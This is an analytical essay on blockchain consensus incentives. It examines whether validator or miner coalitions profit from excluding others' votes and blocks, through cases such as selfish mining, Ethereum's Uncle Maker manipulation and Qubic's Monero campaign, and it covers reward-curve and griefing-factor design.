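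Most Cosmos chains use a shared toolkit, the Cosmos SDK. Its standard reward module divides fees and new coins among all active validators according to voting power, whether or not their latest signatures appear on the chain. A coalition that leaves out other validators' signatures therefore gains nothing at first, and the excluded validators keep earning. The coalition gains once the chain removes them for apparent downtime, because the remaining validators then share nearly the same total. Individual chains can change these rules.

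| Chain and type of income | What happens to missing pay | f(V) | Immediate effect on the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, attestations | Not issued, and other validators' rewards also fall | V², or 0 during a leak | Loss |
| Ethereum, proposers and sync committees | Not issued | V at most | Neutral or a small loss |
| Solana before October 2026 | Other voters share it | 1 | Gain |
| Solana under Alpenglow | Not issued | V, or about V² if the coalition also discards blocks | Neutral or a loss |
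| Cardano | Stays in the reserve | V | Neutral |
| Polkadot | Other validators share it | 1 | Gain |
| Cosmos SDK | Victims still receive it until the chain removes them | 1 after removal | Gain after removal |
| Fees and MEV on Ethereum and Solana | The coalition's proposers collect it | About 1 | Gain |

On a Cosmos chain, a 60% coalition would first need more members, since it falls short of the two-thirds threshold.

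### Making the reward rise with participation

Yeo and Zhang propose to remove the incentive by paying more when more participants take part. If n participants normally take part and only ñ remain, each block pays f(ñ) instead of f(n). Exclusion then costs a member money if

(v / V) × f(ñ) < v × f(n).

Dividing both sides by v × f(n) and multiplying by V gives f(ñ) / f(n) < V. This is the general condition again, with participation measured by counting participants.

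The designer doesn't know in advance how large a coalition will be, so Yeo and Zhang replace V with t, the smallest share of power that can run the chain alone, and require f(ñ) < t × f(n). This condition makes exclusion unprofitable but is much stricter than necessary. With t at one half, the protocol would have to cut total rewards by more than half when a single participant out of thousands went missing.

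Yeo and Zhang also suggest that a linear function can be enough. But with equal powers, a linear function amounts to f(V) = V, so each member earns exactly what it earned before and has no financial reason to refuse. Their example avoids this result by assuming that t is one third and that n is more than three times ñ. If all powers are equal, such a coalition has less than a third of the power and cannot run the chain even at that threshold. The example also conflicts with the rest of their model, which requires t to be at least one half.

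Counting participants creates another problem when their voting power differs. Suppose nine small participants together hold 60% of the voting power and exclude a tenth that holds 40%. A linear rule then pays the nine 90 coins instead of their usual 60, because nine of ten participants remain. A coalition could also raise the count by splitting its members into more identities. Basing rewards on voting power instead of the number of participants avoids both problems.

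To make every exclusion costly, f(V) must be below V for every coalition large enough to run the chain. Near full participation, excluding 1% of the power must therefore reduce total rewards by more than 1%. Yeo and Zhang expect attackers to exclude few enough participants to avoid notice, so small exclusions matter. The rule f(V) = V² meets this condition, since excluding 1% of the power reduces total rewards by about 2% and each remaining member's income by 1%. Yeo and Zhang mention discussions about linking Ethereum's rewards to participation, but its attestation rewards already follow the V² rule.

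The slope also has to make up for fees and MEV, which the coalition can keep in full. If these provide a fraction φ of normal income and the rest follows V², exclusion costs the coalition money only when

φ < V / (1 + V).

The limit is 37.5% for a coalition with 60% of the power, and it approaches 50% as the coalition grows. A chain that earned most of its income from fees would need to use a steeper rule or change who receives the fees.

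A steeper rule makes honest validators earn less whenever others go offline, even by accident. It also lets a small participant lower everyone's pay by dropping out or leaving out other validators' votes.

Yeo and Zhang raise two further objections. The first is that larger rewards for higher participation could cause inflation, but a rule that pays the current amount at full participation and less otherwise avoids this. The second, more serious objection is that a coalition that controls consensus could switch to software that pays a fixed reward. Yeo and Zhang note that this is harder than ignoring a penalty, because members may have to change the protocol itself. Exchanges and users who check blocks with the standard software would also reject the new chain, so the coalition's extra coins would have value only if enough exchanges and users agreed to switch.

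## Excluding other miners' blocks in proof of work

A coalition that discards everyone else's blocks immediately gets a larger share of the blocks, but it doesn't find blocks any faster. Because Bitcoin pays a fixed number of new coins for each block, the coalition's income from new coins rises only when the protocol makes mining easier.

### The delay before exclusion pays

Bitcoin's target is one block every ten minutes, or 144 a day. The difficulty sets how many guesses miners need on average to find a block. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, the software measures how long those blocks took and adjusts the difficulty in proportion to keep the rate near the target. It counts only blocks in the chain, so discarding blocks has the same effect on the difficulty as switching off mining machines.

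Suppose six of ten equal miners start discarding the other four's blocks at the beginning of a 2,016-block period.

| Stage | Blocks added to the chain per day | Coalition's share | Coalition's blocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exclusion | 144 | 60% | 86.4 |
| First 23.3 days | 86.4 | 100% | 86.4 |
| After the adjustment | 144 | 100% | 144 |

The coalition needs 23.3 days to find 2,016 blocks alone. The protocol then cuts the difficulty to 60% of its old level, and the coalition's income rises by two-thirds. The payout function f(V) equals V until the adjustment and 1 afterwards. If the coalition starts halfway through a period, the difficulty falls in two steps, first to 75% and then to 60% of its old level, and the coalition gets the full gain after about 29 days.

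The coalition gains from fees sooner, because it collects all of them from the first day. Todd (2016), in *block publication incentives for miners*, describes the same order for a miner who makes rivals lose blocks. Fee income can rise first, and the difficulty adjustment then restores the income from new coins. Todd adds that a majority miner who drives competitors out of business can save money by switching off some of its own machines. But the six can't switch off too many, because the four may still have their machines and could outmine the coalition if its computing power fell below theirs.

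A majority loses no coins while waiting for the difficulty adjustment, because all of its own blocks survive. *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Bahrani and Weinberg, 2023) treats a majority's ability to take the entire reward as folklore dating back to Nakamoto's paper. When someone raised the possibility on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, Bevand (2017) replied in *Centralizing mining by force* that no technical mechanism prevents it, but that miners who did it would destroy confidence in Bitcoin and so hurt their own income. ZmnSCPxj, a pseudonymous developer, expected that users' software would reject a majority cartel's chain and that a member would eventually betray the cartel.

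### Cartels and threats

In December 2010, Bitcoin developers were already discussing whether a smaller group could profit from discarding blocks, in a thread called "Mining cartel attack". In the simulation they debated, a cartel held back a block it had found until someone else found a competing one, then used its faster network connections to spread its own block first.

Andresen (2010), then one of Bitcoin's main developers, doubted that a cartel could win this race consistently, because a typical computer on the network had eight random connections. A cartel that lost the race would also have wasted its time looking for the next block. Andresen concluded that holding blocks back is never profitable unless the cartel can spread them faster than the whole rest of the network. This turned out to be wrong, but only for cartels with more than about a third of the mining power. Andresen also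 argued that the simulation must be wrong, because two cartels with half of the power each could not both win 59% of the blocks, but a strategy can work against honest miners without working against another cartel.

Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, explained why other miners might go along with a cartel. A block earns money only if others build on it, so miners extend the longest chain when they expect others to do the same. Many other rules would be just as stable if everyone followed them. A cartel with most of the mining power can therefore announce a new rule, and miners who ignore it risk losing their blocks.

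Such a rule might ban payments from certain addresses, and a miner could comply by leaving those payments out. But if the rule is to ignore every block from outside the cartel, an outsider cannot comply.

Kroll and colleagues doubted that a majority attack could pay for itself within Bitcoin, but their argument was about double spending and left out the new coins that excluded miners would have earned. In their model, miners compete until their total spending equals the total reward and no profit remains, so those coins would be profit for a coalition that spent no more than before.

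A minority of miners can also threaten to exclude blocks. *Feather-fork*, a 2013 forum post by Andrew Miller, describes a hypothetical pool with 20% of the mining power that refuses to build on any block containing a payment from a blacklisted address. The pool gives up as soon as someone else extends that block.

1. A miner includes the payment in a block.
2. The pool ignores that block and tries to replace it, starting from the block before.
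3. To succeed, the pool has to find the next two blocks in a row. The chance of this is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

A miner who includes the payment therefore loses 4% of a block's reward on average. The reward was then 25 bitcoins, so the expected loss was one bitcoin, and Miller concluded that the payment would need a fee of about that size. The exact fee is 1.04 bitcoins, because a miner who loses the block also loses the fee. A miner who cares only about income will leave out any blacklisted payment with a smaller fee.

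Carrying out the threat hurts the pool more than the victim. There is a 16% chance that the pool finds the first block but not the second, and so loses a block it would otherwise have kept. If everyone complies, the pool never incurs this loss. But if it targeted another miner's blocks instead of a payment, the victim couldn't comply, and the pool would risk this loss again for every block the victim found.

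Miller also described a stronger threat, in which the pool refuses to build on a chain if either of the last two blocks contains the payment. A miner who extends the block containing the payment then risks losing their own block too, because the pool might still win three of the next four blocks. If all miners care only about income, none of them will include the payment, whatever the fee. The threat fails if miners with more than half of the mining power run the standard software, which accepts any valid block.

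### Selfish mining

Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed in *Majority is not Enough* that a minority can, without threatening anyone, profit from discarding rivals' blocks. Their strategy, selfish mining, resembles the one from the 2010 thread. *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014) credits Bahack with finding a version independently.

The pool keeps each new block secret and goes on mining from it. When other miners find a block, the pool's response depends on its lead, meaning how many blocks its private branch is ahead of the public chain:

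- With no lead, the pool accepts the new block and mines from there.
- With a lead of one, it publishes its secret block immediately, which creates two branches of equal length. The pool mines on its own branch, the other miners mine on whichever block reached them first, and the next block settles which branch survives.
- With a lead of two, it publishes both blocks. Its branch is now one block longer than the public one, so everyone switches to it and the other miners' block is lost.
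- With a lead of three or more, it publishes one block for each block the others find. It stays ahead, so the others' blocks will all be lost.

The pool risks losing a block only when its lead is one. It then loses the block if the other miners extend their own branch first.

Let α be the pool's share of the computing power, and γ the fraction of the other miners' power that works on the pool's block during a tie. Eyal and Sirer calculate how often the pool has each lead, and from that how many blocks each side gets into the chain. For α below one half, the pool's share of those blocks is

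R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

Selfish mining pays when R is greater than α, which requires

α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ).

The threshold is one third if the pool's block always arrives last (γ = 0), and one quarter if the other miners split evenly (γ = 1/2).

| Pool's share of the power | Share of blocks with γ = 0 | Share of blocks with γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.5% | 25.0% |
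| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% |

Bitcoin miners worked on whichever block they received first. Eyal and Sirer argued that a pool could exploit this by filling the network with computers that passed on only its own blocks. This would raise γ to nearly 1 and lower the threshold to nearly zero. They proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which would make γ one half. Later researchers improved the strategy, and Bahrani and Weinberg report that the best version is profitable for a pool with more than about 32.9% of the mining power, even if the pool loses every tie.

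These figures are shares of the blocks in the chain. A selfish pool's income falls before it rises. Take a pool with 40% of the power that loses every tie. Of every 100 blocks that miners find, about 70 stay in the chain, and 34 of those belong to the pool. Honest mining would have earned it 40, so its income drops by about 15%. After about 20 days the difficulty adjusts, and the pool's income rises to 21% above the honest level. The pool needs another two weeks to recover its earlier loss. *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024) also notes that selfish mining brings no benefit until the difficulty adjusts.

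Eyal and Sirer expected a selfish pool to keep growing, because above the threshold each member earns more as the pool gets larger. Once it held a majority, it could stop keeping blocks secret and ignore other miners' blocks. It would then have no reason to admit new members. In 2013, some pools already had more than a quarter of Bitcoin's mining power, and at times more than a third, but Eyal and Sirer knew of none that had broken the rules.

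One possible reason is that users would notice and the coin would lose value, which Yeo and Zhang also assume about exclusion by a majority. Selfish miners can hide their identity by using new addresses, but ordinary selfish mining produces a different pattern of lost blocks than honest mining does. Honest miners sometimes lose blocks when two of them find one at nearly the same time. In Bahrani and Weinberg's model of an honest network, this is equally likely at every position in the chain and doesn't depend on what happened at other positions.

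Bahrani and Weinberg designed a version that leaves no such trace. It makes lost blocks more common but keeps them equally likely at every position, so the record looks exactly like that of an honest network with slower connections. This version is profitable for a pool with more than 38.2% of the mining power, however often honest miners lose blocks naturally. Direct measurements of the network's delays might still show that they were too short to explain the losses. A majority that excluded everyone else couldn't hide this way, because the excluded miners would notice that they had stopped earning.

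### Splitting the reward between competing blocks

Selfish mining is profitable because the losing block in a race earns nothing. Under an alternative called Reward Splitting, two competing blocks each get half of the reward. *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (Aumayr, Avarikioti et al., 2025) proposes dividing the reward in proportion to miners' computing power instead.

The FairChain protocol estimates miners' power from near misses, much as Chen and colleagues suggested. Miners record these near misses, called workshares, in later blocks. For each position in the chain, the protocol divides the reward among the competing blocks and workshares in proportion to the work behind them. A miner who contributed 30% of the work receives about 30% of the reward, even if a competing block takes that position.

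Aumayr and colleagues calculated an attacker's most profitable strategy under each rule. They assumed that honest miners split evenly in a tie, and that a losing block or workshare must enter the chain within six blocks to earn anything.

| Rule | Power above which cheating pays | Share of rewards for a miner with 38% of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | About 25% | More than 50% |
| Reward Splitting | 35% | 40% |
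| Proportional splitting | 38% | 38% |

Eyal and Sirer's formula gives a miner with 38% of Bitcoin's mining power 47.8% of the blocks, somewhat less than the best strategy would. Aumayr and colleagues also compared how much income an attacker could deny honest miners under each reward rule. Proportional splitting protected honest miners best against attackers with more than 25% of the power, and came within two percentage points of the best rule against smaller attackers.

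Neither way of splitting the reward stops a majority from excluding other miners. An attacker who keeps other miners' blocks and workshares out of the chain until the deadline passes gets the full reward for those positions, and a coalition with 60% of the mining power can do this indefinitely. FairChain raises the power an attacker needs, but still pays a fixed total reward to a coalition that has enough. A live proof-of-work blockchain has already adopted the payment rule.

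### Timestamp manipulation on Ethereum

The clearest case of a miner discarding rivals' blocks for profit comes from Ethereum, which used proof of work until 2022. Ethereum adjusted its difficulty with every block, using timestamps that miners set themselves. The longer the gap between a block's timestamp and the previous block's, the lower the difficulty, in steps of nine seconds.

Suppose a miner is working on a block nine seconds after the previous one. If the miner sets the timestamp to eight seconds after, the block becomes slightly harder to find. But when two blocks compete, the one with the higher difficulty wins, so the false timestamp lets the miner beat an honest rival. The rival's block becomes an "uncle", and the rival loses its transaction fees and earns a smaller reward.

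Yaish, Stern and Zohar (2022) named this attack Uncle Maker. Unlike selfish mining, it doesn't involve keeping blocks secret, and one version never earns less than honest mining. They found in Ethereum's public record that F2Pool, the second-largest pool, had been using the attack unnoticed for two years.

Yaish and colleagues found that F2Pool had produced no blocks with a timestamp a multiple of nine seconds after the previous block's. Blocks came about 13 seconds apart, so roughly one in fourteen of an honest pool's blocks should have had such a timestamp. Yaish, quoted by CryptoSlate, said F2Pool moved the timestamp one second earlier whenever the difficulty was due to fall. A co-founder of the pool acknowledged the manipulation.

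F2Pool ended up with fewer uncles and higher profits. Its behavior shows that a large pool will make its rivals lose blocks when it can do so at little expense and without drawing attention. It is weaker evidence about exclusion by a majority, since F2Pool needed no partners and its victims still received part of their reward.

### Qubic's campaign on Monero

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that directs miners' computers to outside tasks, announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a proof-of-work currency designed for privacy. Qubic presented the campaign as a demonstration of selfish mining. Lee and Kim (2025) measured the campaign's results in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*.

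Monero hides who receives each block's reward, so Lee and Kim identified Qubic's blocks from patterns in the data its miners added to them and from records that Monero users had collected from Qubic's network. They checked the results against keys that Qubic published each week. They estimated Qubic's share of computing power from its share of all the blocks they could find, including discarded ones. Qubic had found 13,782 of 58,944 blocks, or 23.4%. Its share passed 50% in some hours but never reached 51% over a whole day, so it never had the lasting majority it would have needed to ignore everyone else's blocks.

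Lee and Kim then identified ten periods in which miners lost unusually many blocks, a sign of selfish mining. The table's last column measures Qubic's income by comparing its surviving blocks with the number Monero would normally produce in the same time.

| Period | Share of computing power | Share of blocks in the chain | Blocks earned as a share of normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campaign | 23.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
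| Ten selfish-mining periods | 28.3% | 25.75% | 25.1% |
| First of the ten | 35.3% | 38.0% | 33.9% |

Qubic's share of the rewards was therefore smaller than its share of the computing power. In the first period, however, its share of the chain exceeded its share of the computing power, but it still earned fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly, because the chain was growing more slowly.

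Eyal and Sirer's theory predicts a loss here. Qubic's blocks usually reached other miners late, so γ was close to zero and the threshold was about one third. With 28.3% of the power, their formula gives 24.6% of the blocks, a little less than Qubic got. In all five periods when Qubic had less than a third of the power, its share of the chain was smaller than its share of the power. In the other five, its share of the chain was larger twice, about equal once and smaller twice. Qubic partly caused one of those last two shortfalls, since its miners repeatedly produced blocks that competed with each other.

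The estimate of Qubic's power depends on finding the discarded blocks. Lee and Kim would have underestimated Qubic's shortfall if they missed some of its discarded blocks, and overestimated it if they missed other miners'. They tried 80 combinations of settings for choosing the periods, and Qubic earned less than its share of the power in every one.

Lower difficulty after the selfish-mining periods did not make up for Qubic's losses during them. Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, based on recent blocks, so an attacker can slow the chain and then mine honestly while blocks are easier to find. Lee and Kim estimate that this brought Qubic about 462 extra blocks between the selfish-mining periods. Over those periods and the gaps that followed them, Qubic still earned only 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the 11,505 that Lee and Kim would expect from honest mining.

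Qubic may have had other reasons to attack. Kroll and colleagues use the term "Goldfinger attack" for one in which the attacker gains by damaging a currency, for instance by betting that its price will fall. But Monero's price was only 1% lower on 17 October than on 1 August, while Qubic's own token had lost 43% of its value. Publicity is a more plausible motive, although Lee and Kim could not measure what it was worth. Qubic said it sold the Monero coins it mined to buy back its own tokens and pay bonuses to its miners.

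## Griefing factors: what censorship costs the censor

Qubic kept attacking Monero although it earned less than it would have by mining honestly. Because some attackers accept a loss, designers need to know how much an attacker can make others lose for each coin it gives up. This ratio is called the griefing factor, G, after the video-game term for spoiling the game for others without gaining from it. If a coalition gives up 5 coins and everyone else loses 14 in total, G is 2.8.

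A designer can calculate G without knowing why anyone would attack. If no attack has a factor above 3, someone who wants to inflict losses of 30 coins must spend at least 10. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) treats the factor as infinite when an attacker can harm others for free or at a profit. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* (George, 2023) excludes profitable actions from the definition, because otherwise an action that benefited both sides could have the same factor as one that harmed both. George also considers it essential to griefing that the attacker gains nothing from it within the system. Under Buterin's definition, a majority coalition's factor is infinite with either a fixed pot or f(V) = V, and is finite only if f(V) is less than V.

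### Why the protocol cannot tell who is at fault

Ideally the protocol would penalize only the side at fault, but it can detect only that a vote is missing. *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (Buterin, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2019) lists four possible reasons: the validator did not vote in time, a majority censored the vote, other computers refused to pass it on, or the network was too slow. Only the first is the validator's fault. Engineers call this problem speaker/listener fault equivalence, because either the speaker or the listener may be to blame when a message goes missing.

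Testimony from other validators cannot always settle the matter. Suppose validator A sends nothing to B and C but behaves normally towards everyone else, or that A sends its messages to everyone, but B and C discard them and claim that nothing arrived. The remaining validators receive exactly the same messages in both cases. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that they therefore cannot tell who is lying, even on a perfectly reliable network.

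Testimony becomes useful when enough validators complain. If at most eight of 31 validators can be dishonest, nine complaints must include an honest one. Cheng and colleagues' protocol, Vigil, makes validators publish signed lists of the votes they have received, and punishes a validator only if more than half of the others accuse it. With the settings in their example, a validator can ignore up to ten honest validators without punishment. A lower threshold would punish innocent validators for network faults. When 2% of messages went missing in their tests, a threshold just above the assumed number of dishonest validators led to false accusations against 91.2% of the honest ones. Requiring a majority reduced this to 0.002%.

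A majority coalition can meet that bar by itself and accuse anyone it likes. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) proves that no protocol with the standard safety guarantees can reliably identify who blocked transactions if half or more of the validators may be malicious. If four honest validators could prove that six others had shut them out, four dishonest ones could fake the same proof against six innocent validators. Even if fewer are malicious, identifying them requires a network that is reliable more than half of the time. The paper describes Ethereum's inactivity leak as a heuristic with unclear guarantees.

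Attackers can therefore use any penalty for absence against their victims. *Max Attestation Matters* (Zhang, Li and Duan, 2024) describes an attack that makes Ethereum validators pay inactivity penalties even though they have followed the protocol exactly.

In a forum discussion, *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper*, Buterin compared two ways to penalize validators when some appear absent. Charging both the validators that appear online and those that appear absent makes censorship expensive, but it lets an attacker make validating unprofitable for everyone. If the protocol charges only those that appear absent, a censoring majority pays nothing on its own chain, and its victims have to start a separate chain and hope that users prefer it. Buterin suggested charging both sides for small faults and capping the losses of validators that appear online during large ones.

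One participant in the discussion objected that honest validators would constantly lose money because of other people's mistakes. Another suggested that censored validators could send disguised messages to prove they were online, but pointed out that a validator could censor itself and use such messages to blame others.

### The collective penalty

In 2015, Ethereum's plans already included charging both sides. Zamfir (2015), in *Introducing Casper “the Friendly Ghost”*, wanted validators to earn the most when all of them took part, and no more than p% of the full revenue when only p% did. That condition still allows f(V) = V, which leaves a majority's griefing factor infinite.

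Buterin's collective penalty is stricter. If the full reward is R and M of N equal validators sign, each signer earns

R/N × M/N,

and the others earn nothing. This is the V² rule that Ethereum now uses for attestations. Suppose 100 validators normally earn 1 coin each, and 50 of them censor ten others. The 90 remaining signers then earn 0.9 coins each.

| Group | Income before | Income after | Loss |
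|---|---|---|---|
| 50 censors | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 10 censored validators | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 others | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The censors lose 5 coins and everyone else loses 14, so G is 2.8. *Risk Sharing in Proof of Stake*, an online proposal that builds on Buterin's rule, gives the general formula for a attackers and v victims:

G = (2N − a − v) / a.

With half of the validators attacking, G is close to 3 when they censor very few others and falls to 2 when they censor the entire other half. Each censored validator loses 1 coin and costs the attackers half a coin between them. The other validators also lose up to half a coin, but there are fewer of them left to harm as the attack grows. (On Ethereum, censoring more than a third of the stake would also start the inactivity leak, which changes the figures.)

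A larger coalition bears more of the loss itself. With 60 attackers, the griefing factor G is about 2.3 for a very small attack and 1.7 if they censor all 40 others.

A minority can also use the collective penalty to harm others by going offline. If ten validators stop signing, they lose 10 coins in total and the other 90 lose 9 in total, so G is 0.9. G is close to 1 for a very small group and falls to one half for a group with half the stake.

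### How low the griefing factor can go

A designer would like both factors to be small, but reducing one tends to raise the other. George traces the griefing factor to a model that Buterin proposed in 2018, which makes this precise. It divides the stake into three groups whose shares add up to 1:

- Group a is online.
- Group b either goes offline deliberately or is honest and gets censored by group a.
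- Group c is offline in any case.

The protocol sees only group a's votes, so it must pay the same amounts whether b is guilty or innocent. Let R(x) be the reward per unit of stake for validators whose votes appear, when a share x of the stake appears, and let P(x) be the payment per unit to the rest. P is negative if absent validators pay a fine. If b goes offline deliberately, its griefing factor is

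{a[R(a+b) − R(a)] + c[P(a+b) − P(a)]} / {b[R(a+b) − P(a)]}.

If a censors b, its factor is

{b[R(a+b) − P(a)] + c[P(a+b) − P(a)]} / {a[R(a+b) − R(a)]}.

Each fraction divides what everyone else loses by what the attacker loses. When nobody is in group c, the two fractions are reciprocals, so they cannot both be below 1. For example, if one is 0.5, the other is 2.

The limit rises to 2 if censors can choose their victims. Suppose half of the stake censors a tiny group, which loses y. The lower reward rate costs the other validators 2z in total, and the censors bear half of that, z. Their griefing factor is therefore (y + z)/z, or 1 + y/z. If the tiny group deliberately goes offline, it loses y and costs the others 2z, so its factor is 2z/y. Both factors equal 2 when y = z. The factor for censorship is above 2 when y > z, and the factor for going offline is above 2 when y < z.

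The collective penalty has y = 2z, which gives factors of 3 and 1. A steeper rule can reach the limit. If each signer's reward fell with the square of participation, (M/N)², both factors would be 2 for a very small attack. But a group that went offline could then do twice as much damage as under the collective penalty for the same loss to itself.

Censorship would cost a coalition more if it had to exclude either all outside validators or none. A protocol could arrange this by requiring each validator to include in its messages all the earlier messages it had seen. A coalition that accepted any honest validator's messages would then also receive the votes it wanted to censor.

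Under this restriction, the rule R(x) = x^1.53 with P(x) = 0 keeps both factors at or below 1.53. If half of the stake censors the other half, the victims lose all their rewards. The censors' rewards fall to 0.5^1.53, or 34.6% of normal, so they lose 65.4%, and the griefing factor is 1/0.654, or 1.53. If 1% of the stake goes offline instead, everyone else's reward falls by about 1.5%, which gives nearly the same factor.

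Other formulas can reduce the griefing factors further. If everyone starts online, R(x) = 2 − 1/x makes both factors exactly 1. But under this formula signers earn nothing once participation falls to half, so a serious software failure could leave every validator that stayed online with no income.

### What the ratio leaves out

A griefing factor measures losses during an attack, not what the attacker earns afterwards. In the example with 50 censors, the attack costs them 5 coins a day. Suppose the ten victims leave after ten days, nobody replaces them, and the protocol divides the same 100 coins among the remaining 90 validators. The censors then earn 55.6 coins a day instead of 50, so after nine days they have recovered the 50 coins they lost, and they profit from then on. The griefing factor during the attack is 2.8 whether or not the censors later profit in this way.

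Income from outside the payment rule also changes the result. Suppose users pay another 20 coins a day in fees, and the validators who remain share them equally. Censoring ten validators then brings the 50 censors an extra 1.1 coins in fees, which reduces their loss from 5 coins to 3.9. The others lose 15.1 coins, so G rises from 2.8 to 3.9. An attacker might also bet on a fall in the coin's price or work for a rival chain. George argues that low griefing factors still protect against such motives, provided the designer can put an upper limit on what the attacker could gain outside the system.

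The ratio also doesn't account for how much each side can afford to lose. The ten victims lose all their income, while the censors lose a tenth of theirs and can probably keep going much longer. A participant in *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper* argued that a large attacker would plan for the penalty and probably have written off the money already. A low factor would then have little effect unless the total cost was more than the attacker could pay.

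George also studies how a few players who enjoy harming others can change everyone's behavior. Each player has a number λ, the lowest griefing factor at which it will attack. A player with λ = 2 would give up 1 coin to make others lose 2, so it would take part in the censorship example, where the factor is 2.8. In one three-player game, cooperation is stable only if every player's λ is at least 4, so a single player with a lower λ can end it. Mutual refusal to cooperate is stable for any values of λ.

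George proves that if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, their willingness to grief doesn't affect which outcomes are stable. A fixed reward pot is an example, if we ignore validators' costs. The others already gain whatever the victims lose, so spite gives them no new reason to censor. George warns that the stable outcome may itself be an attack.

### Paying validators that appear absent

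*Risk Sharing in Proof of Stake* proposes to pay absent validators as much as those who sign. It takes the idea from ancient Rhodian sea law: when a crew threw one merchant's cargo overboard to save the ship, all the merchants shared the loss. Every validator would earn R/N × M/N, whether or not its own vote appeared. The payoffs for the earlier example are then:

| Group | Income before | Income after | Loss |
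|---|---|---|---|
| 50 censors | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 10 censored validators | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 40 others | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The censors lose as much as everyone else combined, so G falls from 2.8 to 1. In general, G is (N − a)/a, regardless of how many validators the coalition censors. A coalition with more than half of the stake therefore loses more than everyone else combined. The validators it censors also keep most of their income, so they have little reason to leave.

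Going offline becomes a much cheaper way to cause harm. If ten validators stop signing, they lose only 1 coin between them, while the other 90 lose 9. Each of those 90 loses a tenth of its income, which could be its entire profit. The proposal still plays down this factor of 9, on the grounds that a small group has little income to sacrifice.

A more serious problem is that validators can earn almost as much without doing any work. *Freeloading Games in Reward Symmetry*, a follow-up to the proposal, calculates when signing is profitable. A validator with voting power w raises participation by w when it signs, and receives a share w of the resulting increase in rewards. Signing therefore earns it only w² times the full reward. Suppose running a validator costs $6,000 a year. For a validator with 1% of the stake to profit from signing, the full reward must be at least $6,000 / 0.01², or $60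 million a year. If absent validators earned nothing and everyone else signed, $600,000 would be enough.

The follow-up adds a minimum level of participation, below which nobody gets paid. A validator then has a strong reason to sign if its vote would bring participation up to the minimum. With 100 equal validators and a minimum of 67%, one stable outcome is that 67 sign and 33 do nothing, provided the full reward is at least about $900,000. But if one of the 67 has a fault, everyone's pay stops. Another stable outcome is that nobody signs, because no validator could reach the minimum alone. The follow-up suggests that validators might sign anyway, because failed rounds would lower the coin's price and therefore the value of their future rewards.

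Partial compensation avoids the worst of both problems. The table compares four rules, again with 100 validators who normally earn 1 coin each. Hybrid Casper, a design Ethereum tested for adding validators' votes to its proof-of-work chain, fines absent validators. The Hybrid Casper figures follow from the formulas that Buterin and colleagues give for normal operation.

| Rule | Payment to each of ten absent validators | G if half of the stake censors ten validators | G if ten validators go offline |
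|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Casper | −1.1 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Collective penalty | 0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Absent validators get half of a signer's pay | 0.45 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Risk sharing | 0.9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

If everyone starts online, paying absent validators half as much as signers keeps both griefing factors at or below 2, the lowest limit possible when censors can choose their victims. A validator with 1% of the stake and yearly costs of $6,000 would sign if the full reward were about $1.2 million, compared with the $60 million that full risk sharing requires. Small validators with high costs might still prefer to lock up their coins, leave their machines off and collect half pay.

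## Driving other validators out, and the slope of the reward curve

Validators who lose money to censorship can withdraw their stake, which usually raises the yield for those who remain. In what Buterin calls a discouragement attack, the attacker exploits this by cutting other validators' income, even at some cost to itself, so that they leave.

Their departure also ends the collective penalty, because Ethereum measures participation as a share of the stake still registered to vote. The censors then earn full rewards again. How much more they earn than before the attack depends on the reward curve, which sets the yield per staked coin based on the total amount staked.

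In the earlier example, 50 censors gave up 50 coins to drive out ten of 100 validators, then recovered the loss in nine days because the protocol kept paying the same total. Ethereum pays less in total when there are fewer validators. On its reward curve, the censors' income would rise only from 50 coins a day to 52.7, so they would need about 19 days to recover their loss.

### Supply and demand for stake

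Buterin describes the reward curve as r = N^(−p), where r is the yield, N is the amount staked and p is the slope. When 1% of the stake leaves, the yield rises by about p%.

| Slope p | Total rewards paid | Rise in a remaining validator's income if half the stake leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proportional to the stake | None |
| 1/2 (Ethereum) | Proportional to the square root of the stake | 41% |
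| 1 | Fixed | 100% |
| Infinite | Whatever keeps the stake at a fixed target | No limit |

A chain that pays its validators mainly from transaction fees has a slope of 1, because users pay about the same total however many validators share it.

Potential validators also differ in the lowest yield they will accept. *Reward curve with tempered issuance*, a 2024 proposal by the researcher Anders Elowsson, calls this the reservation yield. It covers the cost of machines, taxes, the risk of losing the deposit and the inconvenience of locking it up. Ranking potential validators from the lowest reservation yield to the highest gives a supply curve. Its slope, k, is the percentage by which the yield must rise to attract 1% more stake. The amount staked settles where the supply curve crosses the reward curve. At that point, the participating validator with the highest reservation yield earns just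 enough to stay.

### When a small attack pays for itself

An attacker can make staking slightly less profitable for others, so that only those who were close to quitting leave. Suppose a coalition with half of the stake leaves out 1% of all votes. Under the collective penalty, its own income falls by 1%, while the other validators lose about 3% on average, so G is 3. Let k be 1 and p be 1/2.

1. Some of the other validators now earn less than they require, so they leave.
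2. For every 1% of the stake that leaves, the yield rises by half a percent for everyone who remains, including the coalition.
3. Departures stop after 2% of the stake has left. By then the yield has risen by 1%, so the remaining victims are 2% worse off than before the attack. With k at 1, a 2% loss drives out exactly 2% of the stake.
4. The coalition has lost 1% through the attack and gained 1% through the higher yield, so it breaks even.

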